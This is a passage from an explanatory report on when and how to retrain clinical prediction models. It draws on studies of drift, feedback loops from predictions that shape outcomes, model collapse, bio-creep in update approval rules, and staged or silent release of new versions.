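*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining on a schedule with retraining when a trigger fires, using artificial data, computer network traffic and loan records. The number of retrainings was limited, and each new version took effect after a delay. When the model stayed fixed between retrainings, a simple schedule beat both kinds of trigger after sudden or gradual drift, by about 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on the artificial data. A trigger based on the error rate used up most of its retrainings on random variation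 before the drift began, and one based on a statistical drift detector missed gradual change. Triggers did better only when conditions alternated between two states, as they might with the seasons.

None of Dasari's data were medical, but hospitals face similar problems. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) found that detecting drift depends heavily on the number of patients. A trigger that works at a large hospital may therefore be unreliable at a small one. A hospital that needs four months to test a new version can't release one every quarter, and a trigger won't make the testing faster.

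A retraining plan can also combine a schedule with triggers. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* (2026) describes a tool that screens bacteria for antibiotic resistance and a plan to retrain it every six months, and immediately if any of four performance measures falls below its target. But the targets are set at the performance already observed, so chance alone would often push at least one measure below its target. A hospital copying this plan should set the targets somewhat lower.

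Of the ways to update a model, continuous learning keeps it most current. In Dasari's tests, when the model was adjusted slightly after every case, adding full retraining made no practical difference. However, the model was simple and was given the correct answer immediately after each case. A hospital has to wait 30 days to learn whether a patient died within 30 days of surgery, and by then the model may have scored thousands of other patients.

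A model that keeps learning after release also carries greater risks than a locked one. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, describe catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites earlier learning and the model's performance suddenly drops. They also warn of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false records in the training data. These records could affect every later patient, whereas an attack on a locked model's inputs affects individual results. Continuous learning best fits tasks where the correct answer arrives quickly and an automatic check can stop a bad update. One candidate is an implant that learns a single patient's warning signs of a seizure.

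### The argument against regulatory lockdown

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) ask whether a regulator should authorise only the version it reviewed or also allow a model that keeps learning. They call this the "update problem". In their view, the distinction between locked and adaptive models misses the main risks, which are covariate shift, concept drift and instability, where a model may treat similar patients differently. They want regulators to focus on continuous monitoring and rely less on plans that describe changes in advance.

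Locking can also discourage useful updates. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, note that proposing an update costs money, may cause a long delay and suggests that the current product is deficient. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (2026) warns that makers in Europe may lock their models because the device rules there do not explicitly provide for self-learning algorithms.

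The main argument against letting a model change is that a fixed version gives the regulator and the hospital something definite to test. An update can also work worse in practice even when its measured performance improves. Gerke and colleagues discuss a hypothetical alarm that, after retraining, sounds 15 minutes earlier with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Staff might start to ignore it because the patient still looks well when it sounds.

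The evidence on drift supports the claim that locking a model doesn't keep it safe. It gives less support for putting monitoring ahead of advance plans. Monitoring detects a harmful update only after it has reached some patients, while a plan that requires tests before release can stop it earlier. But a plan written in 2019 would probably not have allowed for the pandemic. The two safeguards work better together, and in the United States, approval through change control plans has since made them easier to combine.

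### Different versions for different patients

Updating also raises a question of fairness. Hatherley and Sparrow distinguish changes in one model over time from differences between copies of it at different sites. If two hospitals retrain the same product on their own patients, two people with identical test results could receive different predictions on the same day. One copy might keep improving while another stagnates or develops a bias, so the quality of care would depend on which hospital a patient used. Frequent changes can also leave clinicians unsure how far to trust a model.

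One reply is that local versions can be fairer than a shared one, because they can adapt to groups that the original training data under-represented. Local retraining can also widen the gap between hospitals without making patients at either one worse off. Suppose it raises sensitivity from 75% to 90% at a large hospital and from 75% to 78% at a small one. Patients at both are better off if false alarms haven't increased. The objection is much stronger if the small hospital's version gets worse because it has too few cases to learn from.

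Hospitals could also keep every copy the same through federated learning, in which they train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. This needs compatible data and computing equipment that some hospitals can't afford. A single model may also work best for the largest group of patients and less well for others. Hatherley and Sparrow therefore see a trade-off between consistency across sites and the needs of particular groups.

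Harm is also harder to investigate when sites use different versions of a model. Fierce Biotech's *How will regulators adapt to adaptive AI?* quotes an expert, Tazbaz, who asks what should happen if a model is linked to an adverse event at one of 20 hospital systems but works well at the other 19. Investigators can concentrate on local data and working practices if all 20 use the same version, but they also have to examine the model if each has its own.

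In *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to continuous learning, which is that it uses today's patients to improve care for later ones. They argue that it should therefore generally have an ethics board's review and, in many cases, patients' consent. They make an exception for a device that learns only to help the person using it.

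Sparrow and colleagues argue that continuous learning can't generally be treated as quality improvement, which often avoids research review, because patients still face risks for other people's benefit. They accept that the label is more plausible for a model tuned to one site. Their reasoning may apply more widely than they intend, since a hospital that retrains a model every spring also uses past patients' records to help future ones. As a compromise, they suggest that a few devices keep learning under research rules and the others receive the results later.

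### Choosing an option

No single interval suits every model. A hospital can estimate a suitable interval for a given model by replaying its own records, as the Perth researchers did, and choosing the longest interval that keeps errors acceptable overall and for each patient group.

| What the hospital finds | Reasonable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A new test or software format has altered an input | Convert the input and keep the model | Another change goes unannounced |
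| Ranking and calibration both hold on recent patients | Keep the model locked and continue checking | Drift begins between checks |
| Ranking holds, but risks are too high or too low | Recalibrate and review every cut-off that uses the score | Some groups benefit less than others |
| Ranking is slowly getting worse, and outcomes are reliable | Retrain on a schedule | The new version is worse than the old one |
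| Performance drops suddenly | Pause the model if it is unsafe, and retrain once there are enough new cases | The drop was due to chance |
| Correct answers arrive quickly, and automatic checks can block a bad update | Consider continuous learning | The model learns an error that the checks miss |

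## Retraining on records the model has already influenced

The studies that favour regular retraining used outcomes that no prediction had affected. But when a hospital retrains a model already in use, the model's predictions have affected some of the recent outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such effects, calls a prediction performative if decisions based on it change the outcome it forecasts.

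A model's influence on the records can mislead its next version in two opposite ways. In a self-defeating loop, a correct warning leads to treatment that prevents the event, and the next version learns to rate similar patients as low-risk. In a self-fulfilling loop, staff accept a wrong prediction, which then comes true or enters the record, and the next version learns to repeat the mistake.

### How successful treatment makes patients look safe

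Suppose the deterioration score flags everyone with a predicted risk of 30% or more. It flags 200 similar patients with a risk of 35%, so 70 of them would deteriorate without early treatment. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 21 of these cases of deterioration. The record then shows 49 cases among the 200 patients, or 24.5%.

The hospital then retrains the score on that year's records. The new version gives similar patients a risk of 24.5%, which is below the threshold, and stops flagging them. Without alerts, staff don't treat the next 200 patients early, and 70 deteriorate. The next version learns from those 70 events and starts flagging the group again.

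| Year | Predicted risk | Flagged | Patients who deteriorate | Risk in the new records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Yes | 49 | 24.5% |
| 2 | 24.5% | No | 70 | 35% |
| 3 | 35% | Yes | 49 | 24.5% |
| 4 | 24.5% | No | 70 | 35% |

Every second year, 21 patients deteriorate because they don't get early treatment. The real number would probably be smaller, because doctors would recognise some of these patients without an alert. Testing the new version on the year 1 records wouldn't reveal the problem, because it predicts a 24.5% risk and 24.5% of those patients did deteriorate.

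The old version, by contrast, appears to overestimate risk. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that models prompting the most successful treatment may look the least accurate afterwards. This can also mislead staff who monitor a model into withdrawing one that is working.

### The formal result

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out mathematically what can happen when a hospital repeats this kind of retraining, which they call "naive updating". In simplified notation, let *r* be the risk that the current version predicts for one kind of patient, and let *f*(*r*) be the risk that remains after staff have responded to that prediction. Retraining on the resulting outcomes gives

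next predicted risk = *f*(*r*)

The hospital wants *f*(0), the risk if the prediction prompts no treatment. Naive updating gives it *f*(*r*) instead, and each later update applies *f* again to the previous result. Liley and colleagues show that the predictions may settle into a stable oscillation between two values, as in the table, or converge to a single value, where the score equals the risk that remains after clinicians act on it.

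Predictions can converge if staff use no threshold and instead treat patients more intensively the higher their score. Suppose staff prevent 30% of events at a score of 35%, and proportionally fewer at lower scores. Successive versions then predict 35%, 24.5%, 27.7% and 26.7%, before settling at about 26.9%. At that score, treatment reduces the risk from 35% to 26.9%, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. But staff now prevent only about 16 events among the 200 patients, compared with 21 at a score of 35%.

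The predictions swing up and down because a higher score leads to more treatment, and more treatment leads to a lower score in the next version of the model. The swings die out if treatment responds weakly to the score, but they can persist if the response is abrupt, as when treatment starts at a threshold score.

Liley and colleagues also show that a model's actual performance can worsen even as the methods for fitting it improve. A better method may reproduce the contaminated outcomes more closely. These proofs show what can happen under naive updating, but they don't measure how often it happens or how large the effect is in a real hospital.

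### A national score in Scotland

Scotland has faced this problem with SPARRA, a score that estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for almost the whole population, and general practitioners (GPs) can use it to decide who needs extra care. Version 3 came into use in 2012–13. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built version 4 from the records of about 4.8 million residents between 2013 and 2018, when GPs could already see version 3.

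If a GP's extra care kept a high-risk patient out of hospital, version 4 would have learned that similar patients were at lower risk. Replacing version 3 with it could then divert care away from them. The developers propose showing GPs the higher of the two scores. In the worked example, GPs would see the old 35% rather than the new 24.5%, and the group would still receive early treatment.

Taking the higher score slightly reduced AUROC and calibration. It also requires keeping the old model in service, along with any overestimates it makes. If a new drug really did lower the group's risk to 24.5%, GPs would still see 35%. The Scottish study describes the underestimation as a potential hazard but did not measure it, so SPARRA shows that the conditions for a self-defeating loop can exist in practice, but not that such a loop caused harm.

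### How a wrong prediction becomes the record

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate the self-fulfilling loop with an invented intensive care model. It helps doctors decide who should receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't receive ECMO and dies. Retraining on such deaths lowers the predicted chance of survival to 0%. ECMO might improve enough to save these patients, but the hospital's records would never show the improvement because none of these patients receive ECMO.

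A wrong prediction can also enter the record without affecting the patient's health, much as the pneumonia patient's false diagnosis did.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the loop using 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. They trained models to predict death on the earliest records, then updated them with later ones. Whenever a model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated clinician trusted it, the researchers changed the recorded outcome from survival to death. This change represents doctors switching a patient from treatment to palliative care because of a false prediction.

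False outcomes can outnumber true ones in the retraining data. About 10% of the patients died, and in the main experiments the models started with a false-positive rate of 20% (80% specificity). Of every 1,000 patients, 100 would die, and the model would wrongly predict death for 180 of the 900 survivors. If clinicians always trusted the model, the next version would learn from 280 recorded deaths, 180 of them false.

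When clinicians trusted every prediction, the false-positive rate kept rising as the researchers updated the model. The rate rose more slowly when clinicians trusted only some of the predictions. A model updated every year did much better than one that never changed when there was no feedback loop, but did worse when there was one.

One kind of model kept a stable AUROC while its false-positive rate rose, because its scores had risen for nearly everyone. Patients stayed in roughly the same order, but more of them crossed the threshold. A hospital that checked only AUROC could therefore miss the feedback loop.

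In a follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to slow the deterioration. When the false-positive rate was high, simpler models deteriorated less than complex ones, which can fit the false outcomes more closely. A stricter threshold also helped by producing fewer false alarms, although it would miss more patients who were at risk.

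Human correction helped more than a stricter threshold. The researchers compared two models. The first made errors in 20% of survivors, and half of those errors, chosen at random, were corrected. The second made errors in 10% of survivors, and none were corrected. Both models added about the same number of false outcomes to the first update, but the corrected model deteriorated less. A stricter threshold mainly removes borderline errors, while random correction also removes some of the errors the model is most confident about.

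Both studies describe a worst case. Few doctors would withdraw treatment from a fifth of the patients who could survive, and many false alarms lead only to an extra blood test. But the experiments establish that a silent deployment can't detect this loop, because predictions can't change outcomes if staff don't see them.

### The simulation of 130,000 admissions

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) mostly simulated the self-defeating loop, using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how often doing so prevented the predicted event. They also tested the effect of using more than one model in a hospital.

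| Scenario | What the researchers simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A model that predicts death, retrained once after use | Specificity fell by 9% to 39% |
| A new model after an old one | A model that predicts death, built after a kidney injury model had been in use | Specificity was 8% to 15% lower |
| Two models at once | Models for death and kidney injury, used on the same patients | Each cut the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

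These are relative changes. According to the study's 2022 preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, the 39% figure is a fall in specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Among 100 patients who would survive, false alarms would therefore rise from 56 to 73. Specificity started low because the researchers set every version's threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

Specificity fell to 0.27 even though treatment prevented only 5% of the deaths the model had correctly predicted. That single retraining may have been unusually bad. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when treatment prevented 5% of these deaths, and to 0.41 when it prevented half. Most of the decline came in the first two or three retrainings.

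Part of the decline may come from another assumption, that staff pay too little attention to patients with low scores. To simulate this neglect, the researchers changed the outcome from survival to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly left unflagged. If 100 of 1,000 patients would otherwise die and the model's specificity is 0.44, neglect would add about four deaths, almost as many as treatment would prevent at the 5% setting. Catching 90% of all deaths then requires a threshold low enough to include some of these low-risk patients, which causes many false alarms. Vaid and colleagues state that retraining can harm a model even without neglect, but the main figures include neglect.

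In the scenario with a new model, the training records contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 were linked to kidney injury. Alerts from the kidney model removed between 18 and 185 of those deaths from the record, depending on how effective the response was. A model can thus contaminate another model's training data even if nobody retrains the first one. A hospital's dependency map should therefore list both the data each tool passes to other software and the outcomes its alerts might prevent.

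The last scenario involved no retraining. When staff act on one prediction, the patient's condition changes, and a prediction from another model may no longer apply. Effective accuracy, which counts only the predictions that are correct and still apply, barely changed when staff acted on 10% of correct alerts. When they acted on 75%, it fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. The preprint recommends running every relevant model again after a change in treatment, which means collecting new measurements each time.

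Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely know in advance how often staff will follow a model or how well the response will work. They simulated only models that give yes-or-no answers from intensive care data in table form. The preprint argues that diagnostic models, which identify a condition the patient already has, can't be contaminated this way because treatment can't change a past diagnosis. But diagnostic models can still contribute to a self-fulfilling loop, for example if a radiologist accepts a false finding and the hospital later uses the signed report as the correct answer in training.

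### An estimate from CHARTwatch

How much an outcome is contaminated depends mainly on how often alerts change what happens to patients. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for CHARTwatch, the early warning system in Toronto, in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*.

The researchers surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. The clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act after an alert they agreed with. An alert that a clinician already expected probably changes little, so many correct alerts may not affect the outcome.

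Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining with a 10%, 30% or 50% chance that an alert would save a patient who would otherwise have died. The 10% setting was closest to what they had observed. They estimated that contamination would change CHARTwatch's AUROC by less than 2% at each retraining, but that the changes would add up. If the AUROC started at 0.79 and lost 0.015 at each annual retraining, it would be about 0.72 after five years.

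This is much less alarming than the result from Vaid and colleagues. In their simulation, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining when treatment prevented only 5% of the predicted deaths. The CHARTwatch estimate is probably a better guide for a general ward, because its assumptions come partly from a system in use. Vaid and colleagues had to choose theirs, and their simulation included neglect. The difference between the results suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model, the patients and the simulation's design.

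The CHARTwatch estimate is uncertain. It comes from a research poster, and no full paper seems to have followed by late 2026. The sample was also small. If exactly 10 of 100 alerts had changed an outcome, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Deciding whether an alert changed an outcome also means judging what would have happened without it. The researchers simulated the retraining, so even this study doesn't show what happens when a hospital retrains a live model on contaminated records.

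A small change in AUROC can also hide a change that matters to patients. In the worked example, when the predicted risk for the 200 patients falls from 35% to 24.5%, they might keep almost the same place in the ranking, but they would lose their alerts.

### Comparing the remedies

Most remedies require a log of which patients the model flagged and what staff did next. Suppose staff treated 140 of the 200 flagged patients early and left 60 under normal care. Without a log, the hospital has to regard all 200 outcomes as possibly contaminated, instead of only the 140 from patients treated early. The log should record the score, the model's version, who saw the alert and when, and any change in treatment.

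In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, the lead researcher of the 130,000-admission study urges health systems to promptly start tracking affected patients. The preprint goes further and lists halting model use until better tracking is in place as one of the tradeoffs. That seems excessive for a model that is helping patients, since a hospital can keep using it and postpone retraining. Logging also adds work for clinicians if they have to explain each response to an alert. It doesn't correct the recorded outcomes, because even a perfect log can't show what would have happened without the alert.

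The table applies the other remedies to the 200 patients, whose risk without early treatment is 35%.

| Remedy | What the new version learns about the group | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | A risk of 24.5% | The group loses its alerts |
| Remove flagged patients who did not deteriorate | A risk of 100% | The model overestimates risk |
| Remove all flagged patients | Nothing new | Few serious cases remain to learn from |
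| Hide the score for a random half | 35%, give or take about 9 percentage points | About 10 preventable events each year |
| Use a causal model | 35%, if its assumptions hold | Detailed treatment records and specialist staff |
| Add an equal number of older records | A risk of 29.75% | Slower adaptation to real change |

**Removing contaminated outcomes.** Colacci and colleagues removed patients who had an alert but no event from the retraining data, and found that this may help. The method needs care because every flagged patient left in the data deteriorated. Records from unflagged or earlier patients would dilute this 100% event rate, but the model would probably still overestimate risk.

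Adam and colleagues found in 2020 that removing every patient the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing only the false outcomes. They studied a self-fulfilling loop where false deaths outnumbered real ones, so removing all the flagged patients lost little useful information. In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, removing patients did not fully restore specificity.

A hospital can instead keep these patients in the data and add an input that marks whether staff acted on an earlier prediction. Vaid and colleagues found that models tended to rely too heavily on this input and then did worse on new patients. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports that a similar method, in which the model accounts for earlier predictions, partly solves the problem. But the method's results depended heavily on the rule for turning predictions into decisions. The study used simulated outcomes,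 so it gives reason for caution but does not measure clinical benefit.

**Holding out patients.** If the hospital hides the score for a random group of patients, it can use their outcomes to estimate the risk without alerts. But some of those patients would have events that alerts could have prevented, 10 or 11 each year if the score is hidden for 100 of the 200. Hiding it for only 20 would reduce that to about two, but the estimated risk could then be wrong by about 21 percentage points in either direction, which is too imprecise to tell 35% from 24.5%.

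Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole wards or hospitals to use a model or not. These trials can show whether the model helps patients and can provide outcomes less affected by it, but they may take years, and the model may be out of date by the end. Hospitals can collect such outcomes more easily when they introduce a tool ward by ward. The wards still waiting can supply them without anyone losing access to an existing tool, although their patients may differ from those on the first wards.

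**Causal modelling.** Ordinary retraining estimates the risk under whatever treatment patients received. A causal model tries to estimate the risk under a stated treatment plan, such as normal care without early treatment. In the example, 28 of the 140 treated patients and 21 of the 60 untreated patients deteriorate. If the two groups were equally ill at the start, the risk without early treatment is the untreated group's rate of 21 in 60, or 35%.

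But doctors don't choose at random whom to treat. Suppose they left the 60 healthiest patients under normal care, and 12 of them deteriorated. The risk estimated from the untreated group would then be 20%, which is even further from the true risk than 24.5%. A causal model can adjust for recorded differences between patients, such as age or blood pressure, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient looked well. Balcarcel and colleagues note that such models ideally learn from randomised trials and may be hard to run in real time.

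**Keeping older data.** The model did not influence outcomes recorded before it came into use. Adding 200 older patients, of whom 70 deteriorated, to the 200 newer ones gives 119 events in 400, or 29.75%, which is still just below the threshold. Adding 400 older patients instead gives 31.5%, so the group keeps its alerts. A year later, another 200 treated patients lower the estimate to 29.75%, so the older records only delay the problem by a year.

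Adam and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022. Frequent updates did more damage than rare ones when the team discarded old records as new ones arrived, but not when it kept a large set of old records. This conflicts with the usual advice for drift, which favours recent data. A hospital has to judge whether changes in practice have made its older records more misleading than the model's influence has made its newer ones.

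Some theoretical work is more optimistic about retraining. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. But they also find that retraining on data the model has already influenced can improve the mathematical guarantees of how well it will work for new people. Their example is assigning people to job training, so it is not yet clear whether the guarantees are useful in hospitals.

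Vaid and colleagues conclude that no single way of updating works in every case. A hospital with a deterioration score could reasonably start by logging responses, keeping its earlier records, and collecting outcomes from wards that don't yet have the tool. If a new version predicts a much lower risk for a group that the old version flagged, the hospital should check whether early treatment explains the drop before removing the alerts. Until it knows, it can show staff the higher of the two scores, as the Scottish developers proposed.

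### Training on text and images made by AI

Generative models can enter a self-fulfilling loop even when they aren't used to make predictions. Suppose the maker of the note-drafting tool retrains it on signed notes, many of which began as the tool's own drafts. If doctors overlook a mistake that the tool often makes, the mistake stays in the signed notes, and retraining on them can reinforce it.

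Rare details can also disappear. Suppose a symptom appears in one of every 1,000 notes, and a model that has learned this rate exactly writes 1,000 new ones. There is about a 37% chance that none of them mentions the symptom. A model trained only on those notes would have no examples of it, and neither would any later model trained on its output. Researchers call this kind of loss over repeated rounds of training "model collapse." It is less likely when the training data includes real notes or when doctors add details that the model's drafts left out.

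*Who's afraid of synthetic data?* (Vanin, Hagar and Glazier, 2026) argues that deliberately simulated patients and images can still help train medical AI where real cases are scarce, as with rare diseases. It recommends that developers use such data to supplement real data, not replace it, and test the resulting models on independent real-world data. It is a position paper based on existing research, not an experiment on models retrained from AI-drafted notes.

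Their case also depends on developers knowing which data are synthetic. In a patient's record, a doctor's own sentence and an accepted AI draft may look the same. A hospital can keep them apart by marking AI-drafted passages and saving each draft alongside the signed version, which also shows what the doctor corrected. It needs to start doing this before it plans any retraining, because it may not be able to separate the AI's text from the doctor's later.

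## Testing and authorising each update

Whatever records go into retraining, someone has to decide whether the new version is good enough to replace the old one. A model can get much worse over several updates even if each new version is released only after it does about as well as the previous one on the same recent patients.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a maker can release any version whose AUROC is no more than 0.01 below the previous version's. Some allowance is reasonable, because two equally good models rarely get identical results on the same sample of patients. But ten updates that each lose 0.01 would lower the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.75 without breaking the rule.

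Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. The name comes from drug trials in which a new drug only has to be almost as good as an existing one. If the existing drug was slightly worse than the one before it, standards can fall from trial to trial.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same problem in medical AI. An update was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity or specificity and lost no more than 5 percentage points on the other. Each of the simulated maker's updates lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, switching which measure lost each time. The table applies those steps to a deterioration score that starts with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

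| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| First update | 77.5% | 91.25% |
| Second update | 78.75% | 88.75% |
| Fourth update | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Tenth update | 73.75% | 83.75% |

Each update is acceptable compared with the version just before it, but the second update is already worse than the original on both measures. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 100 deteriorate, the tenth update would miss about 26 cases and raise about 146 false alarms, compared with 20 and 90 for the original.

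A maker could cause this decline without meaning to. Feng and colleagues mention makers who use fewer inputs to make a product simpler or cheaper, or who repeatedly fit their models too closely to the training data. Some changes also serve the maker more than the patient. For example, repeated changes to a product make it hard for competitors to compare theirs with it.

A test at the usual 5% significance level can also pass an unacceptable update by chance, up to one time in 20. If a maker submits ten unacceptable updates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

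### Comparing an update with every earlier version

Feng and colleagues simulated several approval rules, including the four below.

| Compare the update with | What happened |
|---|---|
| The last approved version | Performance declined steadily when each update was slightly worse |
| The original version | Performance varied widely when updates alternately improved and worsened |
| Every approved version, with a limit on expected bad approvals | The rule controlled bio-creep |
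| Every approved version, with a higher limit after proven improvements | The rule controlled bio-creep |

Comparing each update only with the original model allows later versions to lose earlier gains. If early updates raised sensitivity from 80% to 90%, a later version could fall back to 80% and still pass, provided its specificity was better than the original's.

Under the third rule, an approval is bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. The researchers limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over a window of 15 time points. Each round of testing uses part of this allowance, which the maker gets back when the round leaves the window. The comparisons run from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure. In the table of ten updates, comparison with the original would have stopped the second update.

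The fourth rule gives the maker more allowance each time a version proves better than the current benchmark. It rewards new benchmarks instead of approvals because a maker could collect approvals by alternating between two similar models. In the simulations, both of these stricter rules still let most of the useful updates through.

The main weakness is that the rules assume patients and data sources stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) develops approval rules for data that shift over time. A hospital or manufacturer should keep every approved version working and run them all on current patients, since an old test result may reflect an easier mix of cases.

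Small differences also take many patients to measure. If 100 patients in a test deteriorate, an estimated sensitivity of 80% could be off by about 8 percentage points in either direction. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take about 6,100 patients who deteriorate. Comparing two versions on the same patients takes fewer patients, but a small hospital still can't reliably enforce a 1-point limit. It could update less often, or pool its results with other hospitals that use the same version.

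### How a better average can hide new errors

An update can reduce a model's total errors while introducing new ones. For example, the old version might be wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and the new version in 80, but 50 of those 80 might be cases that the old version got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
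| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Counting new errors can underestimate their importance, because staff learn where a model is reliable. If nurses have found that the deterioration score works well for pneumonia, and most of the 50 new errors are in pneumonia patients, they may keep trusting it where it has become worse.

One measure of this problem, called backwards trust compatibility, is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 850 out of 900, or 94%. The measure depends on the cut-off chosen for each version, so it is awkward to apply to models that doctors use to rank patients.

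Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, propose a measure that needs no cut-off. They pair each patient who had the outcome with each patient who did not, then calculate the share of pairs ranked correctly by the old version that the update also ranks correctly. In their example of 11 patients, the update raises the number of correctly ranked pairs from 26 to 28 out of 30. But it reverses one of the original 26, so its compatibility is 25/26, or 96%.

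A higher AUROC guarantees only a minimum level of compatibility:

minimum compatibility = (old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) ÷ old AUROC

If an update raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85, the new version will still correctly rank at least 81% (0.65 ÷ 0.80) of the pairs that the old one ranked correctly. It could reverse the rest, almost a fifth.

Ötles and colleagues also changed the training process so that it penalised these reversals as well as ordinary errors. In a test on intensive care records, this raised compatibility by 0.019 (plausible range 0.005 to 0.035) compared with standard ways of choosing an update, without a significant loss of AUROC. The improvement is small, and the researchers didn't test whether clinicians made better decisions with the more compatible versions.

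A hospital with connected tools needs to check cut-offs as well as rankings. An update that adds ten points to every patient's deterioration score has perfect rank-based compatibility, but it changes who counts as urgent in the scan queue.

### Stability for different groups of patients

An update can also be less stable for some patients than for others. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, tested this on data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their models predicted whether a patient would have a high-risk week, meaning more than three episodes in which glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours. The researchers divided each of four datasets into six periods and compared four ways of updating the models.

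| Training data | Average AUROC | Sensitivity gap by sex | By age | By caregiver's education | By income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period only (no updates) | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest period only | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample of all past data | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

The gaps are in percentage points. Using all past data gave the most stable predictions, and a random sample did almost as well on AUROC. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on only the latest period consistently widened the differences between groups. In their averages, this method gave wider gaps by age, education and income than using past data did, but it gave the smallest gap between boys and girls.

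Up to 7% of predictions changed from one version to the next. Among 1,000 patients, that could mean 70 getting a different answer because of an update, although some of the changes would be corrections. Predictions tended to be less stable for older children, girls, and children from families with lower incomes or less education. For instance, predictions changed at more than a fifth of the updates for 5.4% of children from lower-income families, compared with 3.6% from higher-income families. With so few patients, differences of this size could partly be due to chance.

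The researchers also trained groups of models that performed almost equally well and compared their predictions. Two models from the same group typically disagreed on about 20% to 32% of cases, so a patient's result can depend on which of several similarly performing models the developer happens to choose.

Developers can limit the damage by having the model withhold predictions for patients unlike those in its training data. This generally improved performance on the remaining cases, but the model withheld predictions more often for children in lower-income and less-educated families, so those families would benefit less from the tool.

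All these models were fairly weak, with AUROCs of 0.65 or less, so a better model might be more stable. The study replayed past data and did not affect anyone's care. It does give hospitals a practical check for each update, which is to count how many predictions change and see whether the changes fall mainly on one group.

### Silent trials and staged release

Tests on past records can miss problems with live data. A hospital can look for these problems in a silent trial, or shadow deployment, as was done with CHARTwatch before its launch. When the trial is for an update, the new version runs in the background while staff continue to see the old version's scores. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers this method reasonable and cites precedents in other devices, but expects that choosing the sample size and analysis will be difficult.

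Reviewers can focus on patients for whom the two versions disagree, which is much more practical than checking every chart. In the example of 1,000 cases, the versions disagree on 120, made up of the 70 errors that the new version corrected and the 50 that it introduced.

A silent trial of an update isn't a completely fair comparison, because staff respond to the old version's alerts. In the earlier example of 200 patients with a 35% risk, early treatment reduced the number who deteriorated from 70 to 49. The other 151 now look like false alarms by the old version, although treatment prevented 21 of them from deteriorating. A new version that flagged none of the 200 would appear to avoid 151 false alarms and miss 49 cases. After release, staff would no longer receive the old alerts, and the new version would miss 70 cases. Reviewers should look at what staff did after each old alert before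 counting it as wrong.

In a staged release, the hospital gives the new version to one ward first and extends it to others if the results are good. The hospital should decide in advance what would stop the release, and keep the old version ready to run. The first stage will mainly reveal common problems. If an update seriously misjudges one patient in 500, a first stage of 300 patients has a 45% chance of including such a case. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,500 patients.

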